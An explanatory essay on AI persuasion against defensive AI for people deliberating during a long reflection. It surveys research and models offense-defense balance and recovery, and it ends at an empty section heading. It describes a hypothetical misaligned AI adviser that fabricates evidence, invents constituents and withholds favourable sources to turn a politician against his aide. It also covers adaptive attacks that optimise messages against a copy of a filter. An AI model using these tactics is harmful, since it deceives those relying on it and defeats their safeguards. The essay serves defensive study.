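# AI persuasion against AI-assisted defense: can defensive AI protect people who are deliberating?

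## AI persuasion, defensive AI and the long reflection

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, value or do by communicating with them. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are now better at this in written conversation than skilled human persuaders. Defensive AI is any AI system that protects people from dishonest persuasion. The contest between the two matters most to deliberators, people or groups trying to work out what to believe or value before they act.

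In a hypothetical case, Ruth is trying to decide whether humanity ought to intervene in nature to reduce the suffering of wild animals. For an hour she has been talking with an AI system that argues it should. The system is patient and well informed, and it answers each of her worries. A second AI system reads along and adds a note beside the conversation, saying that the figure she has just heard for animals that die within days of birth is correct, but that most of those animals are fish larvae and insects, and biologists disagree about whether they feel anything. After reading the note, Ruth still has to make up her mind, and she has no established answer to check her conclusion against. The first system, or whoever directs it, is the persuader, and the second is a defensive AI.

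### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which uses threats or incentives that nobody could resist, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. People can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. The paper divides it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which misleads people or exploits weaknesses in their judgment.

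Their full definition of manipulative AI output has three parts. The output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences; it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and this is likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is a special case. A system can also manipulate Ruth without saying anything false, for example by exploiting her loneliness to win her agreement.

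In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion more simply, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They leave out intent on purpose. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to check the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language and who became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted. Jones and Bergen explain in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) that persuasion can also arise in training, because the text models learn from is full of people persuading each other and developers can directly reward a model for output that persuades readers. A defense that only looks for malicious senders would miss these cases. "Persuader" therefore has to include a system whose training favors winning agreement, whether or not anyone told it to persuade.

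The two kinds of persuasion seem distinct in theory, but the people who drew the distinction do not claim that it holds up well in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the case of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about his body. Jones and Bergen think there may be no clear line at all, and give the selective use of facts as an example. This is what happened to Ruth, who was misled by an omission even though the figure was true. But every argument leaves out some facts, and an honest speaker usually omits them because she thinks they are irrelevant. To judge whether an omission misleads, a defensive AI would have to estimate what the listener would have concluded from a fuller set of facts.

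One possible test for manipulation, which Jones and Bergen take from work by Daniel Susser and colleagues, is how the listener sees the change in her view afterwards. If good reasons persuaded her, she understands how and why her view changed and endorses the change, whereas if she was manipulated, she feels "played" once she sees what happened. The test is sensible, but it applies only after her view has changed, and it depends on her noticing that she was influenced.

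People who are protected from manipulation can still make mistakes. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that flawless reasoning can lead to harm when a fact is missing. For example, good arguments might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal containing an ingredient the child is allergic to.

### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible decisions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are its best-known advocates. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which the period begins once humanity's long-term potential is secure and people can take time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page collects estimates of its length, from "centuries (or more)" up to perhaps a million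 years.

MacAskill argues for the long reflection from the history of moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified. People today probably hold some views that are as bad, without knowing which ones, so it would be reckless to let present values permanently determine the long-run future. Settling other star systems is the usual example of a decision that should wait.

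Critics doubt that the sequence is possible. According to the EA Forum entry, they object that reducing existential risk to almost nothing would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space colonization, global governance and cognitive enhancement, the same decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. It is also unclear how much AI could shorten the process. Stefan Torges's essay *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Manipulation remains just as much of a problem if these doubts are justified. If the critics are right that the big decisions cannot wait, people will deliberate about them sooner and under more pressure, with less time to build defenses.

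Persuasion matters more in the long reflection than in ordinary politics for two reasons. The more obvious is that its effects may be irreversible. Voters who fall for a demagogue can usually vote him out, but a civilization that acts on a bad conclusion about the purpose of the future may face lock-in, where a belief or value becomes practically impossible to revise.

The other reason is that many of the questions have no agreed answer to check against. Trial data can show that a chatbot has misstated a vaccine's side effects, but no measurement will settle whether a future of uniform bliss is better than a varied and troubled one. If a chatbot argues that it is, Ruth can't detect a bad argument by its wrong conclusion, because nobody can show her that the conclusion is wrong. She and her defensive AI have to judge the argument itself, or how it reached her.

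The participants also could not simply exclude AI. MacAskill has suggested that AI systems do moral philosophy during the reflection and present arguments to people, who would keep the final judgment. This division of labor is attractive, but it would expose people throughout the reflection to what may be the most persuasive speakers in history.

### Advisers, argument checkers and filters

El-Sayed and colleagues name three features of AI persuasion that make it hard for people to police unaided: a model can adjust its strategy to the user's replies in real time, it can shift a view over a long conversation in steps too small to notice, and there are far more conversations than human reviewers could read. The third is a fairly direct argument for using AI reviewers. These could take several forms, which differ in what the reviewer sees and what it is allowed to do.

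An AI adviser watches the user's conversation, or discusses it with her, and warns her, but she still decides. Because it follows the whole exchange, it can detect patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a persuader returning to the same fear every ten minutes. Researchers have begun testing such advisers in experiments. *Design sketches for angels on the shoulder*, a set of proposals for decision-support tools, describes more ambitious "guardian angels" that would flag choices a user might seriously regret and help her think through what she endorses. An adviser protects a user only if she listens to it, and it is one more AI system that can influence her.

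An argument checker has the narrower job of testing an argument's claims and inferences, such as whether a figure is right, whether the cited work supports it, and whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't need to know who is speaking or to whom. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool called "rhetoric highlighting", which would flag persuasive but misleading sentences and sentences that misrepresent the work they cite. Such a checker could well have caught the claim about fish larvae, but it would not have caught a persuader that held back its weakest argument until Ruth was tired.

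A filter decides which messages reach the user. Spam filters are a crude example. A filter against manipulation would need a classifier, a program that sorts messages into manipulative and acceptable, and a rule for handling doubtful cases. El-Sayed and colleagues list classifiers built from language models among the possible countermeasures. The filter has the most power of the three, and its mistakes are the hardest to see, because Ruth can read a warning and disagree with it but has no chance to judge a message the filter blocks.

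One product could do all of these jobs, and some probably will. The distinction still matters because an adviser's error gives Ruth bad advice, while a filter's error leaves her with less to consider.

### The offense-defense balance

AI persuasion and AI-assisted defense can be compared using the offense-defense balance, a concept from security studies. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally defines it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe trace two ways of describing the balance to the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), one based on how much each side gets for what it invests and the other on how much a side gains by moving first. Like most later writers, they use the first. For persuasion, the balance compares how much protection a defender achieves with how much harm a persuader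 causes for the same effort.

Older definitions express the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio can change as both budgets grow. They write the attacker's expected success as a function of both investments, E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and then examine how expected success changes when A and D rise together.

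Their model of software flaws shows why this matters. A program contains N undiscovered flaws. Attacker and defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none remain. The attacker profits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose N is 10 and both sides invest equally. The attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws when each side invests one unit of effort and 2.5 when each invests five, so higher investment helps him at first. At nine units each he is back to 0.9, and at ten he has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low investment the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed, but with enough investment the defender closes them all.

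The result holds only if full coverage of a weak point makes it safe and the defender can afford to cover every weak point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, about ten times as many get through. A ship also cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides therefore favors the attacker in this case.

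Some forms of persuasion resemble software flaws, and others resemble missiles. This is only an analogy, because Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the nearest case, cyberattacks that work by tricking people, to future work. Known fallacies, misquoted studies and stock psychological tricks are like software flaws, because a defender that has learned to spot one can check for it in every conversation. Misleading selections of true facts are more like missiles, because each new argument uses a different selection and has to be countered separately. Warnings are also less reliable than software patches, because a reader may still be moved by an argument after seeing a warning about it, while a patched flaw is harmless.

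Equal budgets are also an assumption. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift toward those with AI expertise, money and personal data, and Ruth's side may have less of these than the other side.

### Two measures of a defense

Evaluating a defense against AI persuasion requires measuring how much it lowers both the persuader's success and the success of honest speakers. The second measurement is needed because a person who blocks every argument is no longer deliberating. Military defense is a poor guide in this respect, because an army loses nothing by stopping every enemy.

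Suppose that without protection, a manipulative AI persuades 40 of every 100 listeners and an honest speaker persuades 30. One defense cuts these figures to 10 and 27, and a second cuts them to 10 and 9. Measured only by resistance to manipulation, the two defenses are equally good, since each reduces the manipulative AI's success by three quarters. But the second defense has mostly made people harder to persuade, whoever is speaking, and they could get the same effect by refusing to listen to anybody.

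The second number covers more than false alarms, the cases in which a defensive AI flags or blocks an honest message. An honest message that is flagged may still convince its reader, and a user who sees warnings all day may come to distrust honest messages that carry no flag. Measuring either number requires someone to tell the honest speakers from the manipulative ones. This is easy in an experiment, where the researcher assigns the roles, but outside the laboratory the line between selection and distortion is blurred, and two fair-minded evaluators could score the same defense differently.

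People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. Some hold that defensive AI can protect deliberators well enough without burdening honest speakers too much. Others expect persuaders to keep the advantage however good the defenses become. A third group proposes limiting how much powerful AI persuasion reaches deliberators in the first place, rather than relying on defensive AI to counter it.

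## The case that defensive AI can protect deliberators

The optimistic view is that AI systems can learn to tell manipulation from useful information, and that enough people will adopt such systems in time. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of this view in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She drew heavily on ideas from another researcher, Carl Shulman, who has since developed the view further. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the view independently.

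### Filters before powerful persuaders

Barnes lists four points where society could intervene. Developers could avoid building highly persuasive AI, and people could limit the time they spend with it. Society could learn to recognize which systems manipulate and which usefully inform, then ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them. Developers could build AI that identifies manipulative content at scale, so people can filter what they read. People could also get other help, such as training in critical thinking or a way to verify that they are talking to a human.

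She is most excited about recognizing manipulative systems and filtering manipulative content. She thinks it is hard to hold back persuasive AI while everyone is so keen to build powerful systems, and she doubts that critical-thinking lessons and human verification would scale.

A filter in her sense can edit content instead of blocking it. For example, she suggests a browser extension that alters text and video to deliver the same ideas without the charisma, such as by using less attractive actors. Ruth would still see the argument for intervening in nature, but in flat prose. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, industry groups or governments also enforce standards of truthfulness for AI, and most people install extensions that hide content unless it comes from a certified human or a certified AI. On disputed questions, the certified systems tend to report what different groups think, which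 keeps most people fairly happy with them.

Barnes thinks there is probably a "point of no return", after which the people who control persuasive systems can co-opt any attempt to certify AI as truthful. If people adopt good enough filters before then, she expects the filters to protect them. Persuasive AI has arrived before the filters, but the point of no return may still be some way off. An AI meets Barnes's standard for "highly competent persuasion" if people talk to it for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie, and about half of them then trust it above other sources for days. If such a system won over even the people who had adopted good filters early, her claim would be wrong.

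### Advisers with a public record

In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Shulman describes how AI advisers could change politics, using COVID-19 as his main example. The US government paid for vaccine production before the trials had finished, but he thinks it should have spent at least ten times more. Officials held back partly because they feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed. Shulman imagines a public adviser, "HonestGPT", that everyone knows gives the best available estimates. Politicians who followed its advice could cite it if things went wrong, and those who went against it would look much worse to voters.

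The episode summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, draws a comparison with journalism. A reporter who invents an interview loses his job, but one who reports selectively usually keeps it, because there is no agreed standard for selective reporting. Once AI advice has a proven record, ignoring it could become as clear an offense as fabricating a balance sheet.

Shulman thinks the political effect could be enormous even if only 5 percent of voters took the advice seriously and voted accordingly.

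People would still need a reason to believe the adviser, since a persuader could build a fake adviser. Shulman looks to replication for that reason. If people of every party and religion train models to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques (methods for examining a model's internal representations) to find what the models represent as true, he expects them to get the same answers. Geologists of different faiths similarly agree about plate tectonics, and a casual voter can take their agreement as a signal without following the geology. Shulman admits that a bystander may be unable to tell truth-tracking systems from imitations, so he wants the models to be trained and audited with help from people each faction trusts.

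This part of the case would fail if separately built models with good forecasting records kept disagreeing about contested facts in ways that matched their makers' politics. It would also fail if the models agreed but leaders kept ignoring them and faced no consequences.

Shulman would also test what readers come to believe, which could catch the kind of omission that misled Ruth. An argument checker could pick questions with known answers, such as what government statistics show about wheat production in Iowa, and measure whether reading an article makes people's answers less accurate. In Ruth's case, the checker could ask listeners what share of the animals that die within days of birth are mammals or birds. If most of them guessed far too high after hearing the persuader, its statement was misleading, even if the figure it gave was accurate. The test can't cover whether fish larvae feel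 anything, because nobody knows the answer.

### The defender's advantages

A defensive AI has Ruth's cooperation. It can ask her which kinds of influence she would resent, while a manipulative persuader must infer her weaknesses from what she writes. She might tell the AI to speak up whenever someone plays on her guilt about eating meat. She can also agree in advance to sleep on any large change of mind. An experiment could compare AI advisers that have interviewed their users with advisers that see only the conversation. If the interviews made no difference to how well people resisted manipulation, that would suggest cooperation adds little protection.

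People may ask defensive AI for the wrong kind of protection. Shulman worries that someone might ask an AI to help "maintain my good ethical values" and get a system that shields those values from every honest objection. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is that it will make it hugely better.

The defender should also have more time. A persuader in a live conversation has to answer within seconds, though it can prepare in advance, while a checker can look up the cited study, read the studies that disagree with it and report back the next day. During a long reflection Ruth would have no urgent deadline. The checking would also be cheap, and Shulman expects that a watchdog organization could check a billion claims. To test the argument, researchers could give the same checker ten seconds, an hour and a day, and see whether it makes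 fewer mistakes with more time. If it doesn't, or if people have stopped caring by the time the correction arrives, the extra time won't help.

Spotting a trick may also be easier than inventing one, just as a card trick looks obvious once someone has explained it. The memo *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes a procedure based on this idea. In a secure setting, developers train a persuader to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. A second AI studies the conversations for manipulation techniques that humans can understand. The developers then train narrow detectors to recognize these techniques, give the detectors to the people in the experiment, and train the persuader again, repeating the cycle until it stops finding new techniques. They never release the manipulative persuader, so a released system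 would have to invent its tricks on the spot, and the detectors have probably already been trained on those tricks.

This could protect people quite well from a developer's own models. It would protect them less from a persuader that someone trains to manipulate and then releases, because its techniques may be newer than the detectors. The memo also concedes that the method won't scale to superintelligent AI, that some techniques may be beyond human understanding, and that the detectors would miss a system that undermines a group by tactically leaving out anything good about it. The detectors would not be catching up if every round of training turned up as many successful new techniques as the round before.

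The defender can use an AI model as good as the persuader's. Whether that is enough depends on how the balance between them changes as both improve, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Researchers could test this by upgrading both together and measuring how often people still fall for manipulation. A rising rate would mean that equal AI models favor the persuader.

Developers may also find it easier to train a model to persuade than to train an equally capable one to defend. Barnes points out that to train a persuader, developers only have to ask people whether it persuaded them, but to train a system that explains things correctly, they need experts to check the explanations. One commenter on her essay thinks this gap is widest in philosophy, where people can report that an argument persuaded them but have little idea what would make it correct. This is a serious problem for a defense meant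 to protect moral deliberation.

### Asymmetric weapons

A defensive AI could encourage methods of persuasion that work better for truths than for falsehoods. The blogger Scott Alexander calls these methods asymmetric weapons because they favor whoever is right. His standard example is logical argument, whereas violence and slick rhetoric serve either side about equally well. The memo applies this distinction to AI, calling a technique symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths. Developers could train advisers to use asymmetric techniques and to flag symmetric ones in other speakers.

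This argument bears most directly on how much a defense burdens honest speakers. If Ruth's adviser discounts flattery and rewards sound inference, honest speakers lose little, but a persuader arguing for a false conclusion has to give up its best methods.

Shulman gives an example from science. Perhaps half of the studies in leading journals fail to replicate, often because researchers choose how to analyze and present their data after seeing them. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan and publish accepted studies whatever the result. According to Shulman, these studies replicate about as often as their reported results imply. The rule burdens honest researchers little and removes a convenient way to produce false results, although it would not stop someone from inventing data.

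Shulman wants to find rules like this for reasoning in general. Developers would train an AI to deceive people while obeying a set of rules for good argument, and would tighten the rules until deception fails and honest argument still succeeds. The set should be small and simple, so that nobody can build the answers they want into it. One candidate rule is to ask whether an argument would still be convincing if the political sides were reversed. As an early step, he cites work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-4 wrote programs with hidden security holes and researchers tested procedures for getting correct code without the holes. They made some progress but did not catch everything.

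The argument fails if false conclusions persuade people as well as true ones when both sides use only the approved methods. Researchers can measure this in experiments where AI argues both sides of a question. A false argument could also follow every rule but be too complicated for anyone to find the error, a known problem in AI debate, where two systems argue before a human judge.

### Competition between interested parties

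Ruth might even reach the truth by listening to two advisers that both want to sway her, provided they want opposite things. The economists Milgrom and Roberts examined this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). The parties in their analysis provide verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but not forge them.

Suppose Ruth is deciding how much to give to a program that vaccinates wild foxes. She knows that a trial of the program cut deaths by 20, 40 or 60 percent, but not which. An AI system whose goal is to maximize her donation has the trial report. It can show her the report or withhold it.

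If Ruth is sophisticated and knows the system's goal, she needs no other source. A system with a figure of 60 would show it, so if she sees no figure, she can rule out 60. A system with a figure of 40 would show it too, because otherwise she would assume the worst. She can therefore conclude that a withheld figure is 20. But if Ruth is naive, she infers nothing from the missing figure and guesses the middle one, 40. Whenever the true figure is 20, the system withholds it and she gives too much.

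Suppose a second system has the same report, but its goal is to get Ruth to give as little as possible. If the figure is 20, the second system shows her the report, and if it is 60, the first one does. If it is 40, her guess was already right. Ruth now reaches the truth every time, without knowing either system's goal. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for this is that, whatever the truth is, some party must want it known.

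Ruth's protection in this example depends on the two systems having opposed interests. If both wanted her to give more, neither would reveal a figure of 20, and she would be no better off than with one system. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated listener, but that it can reduce or remove her need for sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Markets do not reliably supply this opposition. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model buyers who read too little into what a seller leaves out, and show that competition between firms does not always prevent them from exploiting these buyers.

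A defensive AI could act as the missing opponent and present whatever the persuader leaves out, as Ruth's adviser did when it told her about the fish larvae. This works only if the adviser has access to the same evidence as the persuader and Ruth reads and understands what it shows her. The model's result would not carry over to real listeners if people who heard two opposed AI systems with the same verifiable evidence ended up no closer to the truth than people who heard only one.

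### Moral questions

Several of these assumptions fail when the question is moral. No document can prove to Ruth that a fox's suffering matters more than a larva's. In the vaccination example, both systems have the true figure and differ only in their goals, but in a moral dispute neither may have the answer. Some correct conclusions may also have no advocate, either because those who would benefit, such as larvae, can't hire one or because nobody has thought of the conclusion yet.

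The result still applies to parts of a moral argument. Opposed systems have an incentive to expose each other's false factual premises and to find counterexamples. If one system defends a moral principle, the other gains by describing a case in which the principle implies something Ruth finds plainly wrong. She can examine the case for herself, but the exchange can't prove that she should give up the principle, since she could reasonably keep it and give up her reaction to the case instead.

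Shulman expects more than this. He notes that people have often defended bad moral views with bad factual claims. For example, some argued for barring women from a profession by claiming that women didn't want to enter it, though the ban would be pointless if that were true. Better checking of such claims would have weakened those views without settling any question of pure value. For the questions that remain, he proposes finding rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to the open ones. One test would be whether an AI that follows the rules could forecast quantum mechanics using only the data available in 1900.

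Success there would be impressive, but it would show only that the rules work for physics. Moral reasoning may also depend on starting intuitions, which the rules do not supply. Shulman's extension to ethics would have failed if AI systems followed the same tested rules and agreed on all the facts, but still reached different moral conclusions depending on how their developers had trained them. Barnes herself suspects the larger danger is that developers might solve AI alignment in a narrow sense while people still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasive AI from damaging their reflection.

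## The case that the persuader keeps the advantage

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has written about AI safety for many years, shares Barnes's suspicion that people lack the philosophical competence to cope with persuasive AI. He also fears that AI will persuade people of bad ideas and that they will then ask their own AI systems to lock those ideas in.

Suppose the persuader convinces Ruth that humanity must remake every wild ecosystem and that anyone who objects is making excuses for suffering. She could then tell her AI adviser to stop raising doubts and to block any message that might change her mind. The adviser would obey because it was built to do what she wants, and the persuader has changed what that is.

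### Dai and Christiano on bad deliberation

In an online exchange, Dai asked the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose because people fail to deliberate correctly. Dai's answer was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed about 10 percent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent from "hard" ones. Neither man based his figure on data.

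Christiano considers bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, and he guesses that it receives between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. He also thinks the easy failures come mainly from people's ability to lock in a poor view, rather than from ordinary mistakes in reasoning.

Christiano and Dai differ over whether people eventually recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that permanent decline in how people reason would be widespread. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanence, since nobody can observe the far future, but he thought the decline already under way was severe. He knew several people who were certain that fraud had decided the 2020 US election, and he couldn't talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with a lot of his money, feared for Dai's life because he was going to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Christiano's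 lower estimate makes sense only if nearly everyone eventually recovers, and Dai asked him why he was so confident of that. Dai's anecdotes show that false beliefs can survive correction by a friend, but not how long they last.

Dai has a theory of why recovery might fail. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and he thinks they spread because societies that adopted them won wars and grew richer. People also hold beliefs partly to signal intelligence or loyalty, so without outside pressure their standards could drift as clothing fashions do. Christiano's proposal, in which AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate, would remove much of that pressure.

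Christiano admits that losing competition is scary. He thinks it could perhaps halve the easy failures, though it would do little about the hard ones. But he also says that violence and insecure property are essential to many of the scenarios where reasoning gets much worse. A long reflection would be safe by definition. If Christiano is right about the causes, that safety should help people recover from bad reasoning. If Dai is right, it removes one of the things that used to correct them.

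### Easier to persuade than to be right

Dai agrees with Barnes that a persuader is easier to train than a defender, because developers can measure a change of belief directly. To train a defender, they would need to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Ruth could avoid the problem by cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other people, who might be repeating what an AI told them. Dai rejects this because it would also stop Ruth's moral development.

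The same difficulty affects attempts to build an AI that is good at philosophy. If professional philosophers graded the model's arguments, they would reward whatever they found convincing. The developer could penalize the model each time it convinces the graders of something provably false. That would help with questions that have proofs, but the model might still convince graders of false answers to other questions, which include most of those a long reflection is meant to address.

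In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), Dai discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their other abilities. He expects AI to improve more slowly at philosophy than at coding, mathematics or manipulating people, because training needs either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy offers neither. He warns that AI might even slow philosophy down in absolute terms if it is better at convincing people of plausible ideas than at making real progress.

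Dai pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 replies. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree already disagree about what follows from it. AI could extend the tree far beyond what Ruth has time to read, and she would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for her. But Dai also sees a possibility that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

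In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Judging by related fields such as the philosophy of mathematics, he thinks this could take at least several decades. He has also questioned the plan to train detectors on an AI that argues for known truths and falsehoods, because philosophy may have its own deceptive techniques that developers can't find by training on other subjects.

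A researcher who answered him was more hopeful, arguing that people have always applied habits of reasoning from questions with clear feedback to questions without it. Evolution selected human ancestors for practical success, and this also made their descendants better at philosophy than chimpanzees. This is a good reply, and it supports Shulman's plan to test rules of reasoning on questions with known answers. But the improvement took a very long time, and nobody was training a system to exploit the gaps in people's reasoning in the meantime.

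People also have some natural protection. If an argument reaches a monstrous conclusion, such as that a whole class of people has to die, gut feeling may stop a person from accepting it even when she can't find the error. Careful reasoning can also correct a bad gut feeling. Dai accepts that these checks often work against human manipulators. But both can fail at once, as when someone reasons her way toward what she already wants to believe, and he doubts that they would hold against a much stronger persuader.

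Dai also argues that the people who are easiest to protect are those who have stopped deliberating. A person who is sure of her values can tell her AI to block everything that might change them, but someone who is morally uncertain needs to hear arguments that might show she is wrong. So the people who take deliberation most seriously are the most exposed.

Someone can accept most of these arguments without expecting disaster. One commenter on Dai's post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) agreed that humanity risks losing a lot of value and should put more effort into philosophy, but did not agree that a fairly good future requires great philosophical progress. Dai answered that he saw few other ways to protect human values from AI. The commenter's position fits the arguments better, because they give reasons to expect the persuader to have an advantage but don't establish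 how large it is.

### When the persuader is the adviser

So far the persuader has been a stranger, and Ruth's own adviser has been watching. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) considers a persuader that people already rely on for advice. In its main example, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, aims to make a busy politician distrust his longtime human adviser.

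The politician has good reason to listen to the AI. It once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, he dismissed them, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes graphs, fabricated by the AI, that appear to show the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were consistently wrong. His inbox fills with emails from constituents, some of whom do not exist, about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When he asks the AI for evidence in the adviser's favor, it gives him the weakest it can find. All six sources that seem to confirm the charge against the adviser trace back to the AI.

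An AI can persuade a politician without unusual eloquence, because people tend to believe a source that has been right before and to believe what the people around them believe. An AI that a whole government uses benefits from both. It also summarizes what the politician reads, so it can often mislead him without stating a falsehood, by choosing what to include. He could check everything himself, but he would work more slowly than rivals who trust their AI.

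A second AI could expose the first one's lie, but only if it had that goal and was able to detect the lie. Even then, the politician might side with the AI he likes better, or dismiss the lie as one of the mistakes AI systems make.

One reader of the essay cites a recent case in which British police banned the supporters of an Israeli soccer team from a match. Their evidence included an earlier visit to Britain that an AI system had made up. The AI was not trying to persuade anyone, so the case shows only that officials will act on AI claims without checking them. The truth also came out, and the local police chief resigned.

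Another commenter objected that politicians already depend on advisers with agendas. Technical experts, for instance, often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and many have political biases. They have some influence, but they do not control politicians, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of roughly the same size, unless decision-makers could no longer follow events even with help from opposing advisers and the simple default choices became catastrophic.

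The essay's author answered that human advisers have limited influence because each reaches few decision-makers and the politician still does most of the thinking about whether to believe them. In the author's view, an AI that reads the politician's documents and drafts his replies would take over much of that thinking. The author and the commenter were partly discussing different systems, since the author had in mind AI that beats humans at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The commenter agreed that politicians would be strongly tempted to defer to AI that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

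The commenter's two conditions do not both hold during a long reflection. Ruth may well lose the ability to follow the philosophy, but waiting is not catastrophic, so nothing forces her to defer before she understands. The comparison with human advisers is therefore more reassuring for her than for a politician in a crisis, provided she keeps using the time she has.

### Repeated attempts

A persuader that has Ruth's trust can be patient. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that the AI has to succeed only occasionally, on particular decisions, while people may have to stay alert all the time.

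Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at persuasion has a 1 percent chance of working and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To lower that to 5 percent, a defense would have to reduce the chance per attempt from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

Real attempts are not independent. If Ruth catches the system in a lie, she will trust it less, and her adviser can learn from the failed attempt. A persuader can avoid these setbacks by practicing in private. If it has a copy of her filter, it can mount an adaptive attack, which is persuasion optimized against that particular defense. Suppose the filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 manipulative messages. The persuader can write 5,000 drafts, run them through its copy, and send Ruth the best of the five or so that pass.

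This works best against a fixed defense that the persuader can copy. A defender can update the filter or keep it secret. The drafts that pass may also be less persuasive than the ones it blocked, in which case the filter still provides some protection.

### Recovery

The calculation for 100 attempts treats a single success as final. If people can recover from being misled, the important long-run figure is how many are misled at any one time. A simple model, using only invented numbers, shows how this figure depends on recovery.

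Each month, persuaders mislead a share *a* of the people who are not yet misled, and a share *r* of the misled people recover. The misled share of the population, *m*, stops changing when the two flows are equal:

a(1 − m) = r × m, so m = a / (a + r).

If *a* is 5 percent and *r* is 15 percent, the misled share settles at 5/20, or 25 percent. If misled people also switch off the adviser, as Ruth did, so that only 1 percent of them recover each month, the misled share settles at 5/6, or about 83 percent, even though the persuader is no better at misleading people.

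Resistance would have to improve enormously to make up for this. Halving *a* would still leave 71 percent of people misled. To return to 25 percent, the defense would have to cut *a* to a fifteenth of its original value. The share of people misled depends only on the ratio of *a* to *r*, so recovery matters as much as resistance.

A short study could easily miss the difference between the two recovery rates. If nobody is misled at the start, the misled share after three months is about 12 percent with the higher recovery rate and 14 percent with the lower one. After a year the figures are 23 and 44 percent. Researchers who measure people's beliefs right after a conversation would learn about *a* but almost nothing about *r*, which is why experiments on correcting people afterwards are valuable.

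Lock-in is the case in which *r* is zero. Everyone is then misled eventually, and a better defense only slows this down. If persuaders permanently captured just 0.1 percent of the remaining people each month, they would have half the population in about 58 years, which is short compared with the centuries some people propose for a long reflection.

The model gives everyone the same rates and ignores the effect people have on each other, although misled people would probably mislead their friends. It also assumes that somebody can tell who is misled. On moral questions nobody can do this reliably, and researchers could at most observe whether people still hear serious objections and sometimes change their minds.

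Neither Dai nor Christiano used this model, but it helps explain the gap between their estimates. Dai's figure makes sense if recovery is close to zero for many people, and Christiano's if it stays well above zero for nearly everyone who has not locked in a view. Christiano's preferred remedy also aims at recovery. He would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, restrictions he himself calls "paternalistic". Under such a rule, Ruth could tell her adviser to be quiet for the evening but could not order it to block every objection for the rest of her life.

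## The case for limiting exposure to persuasion

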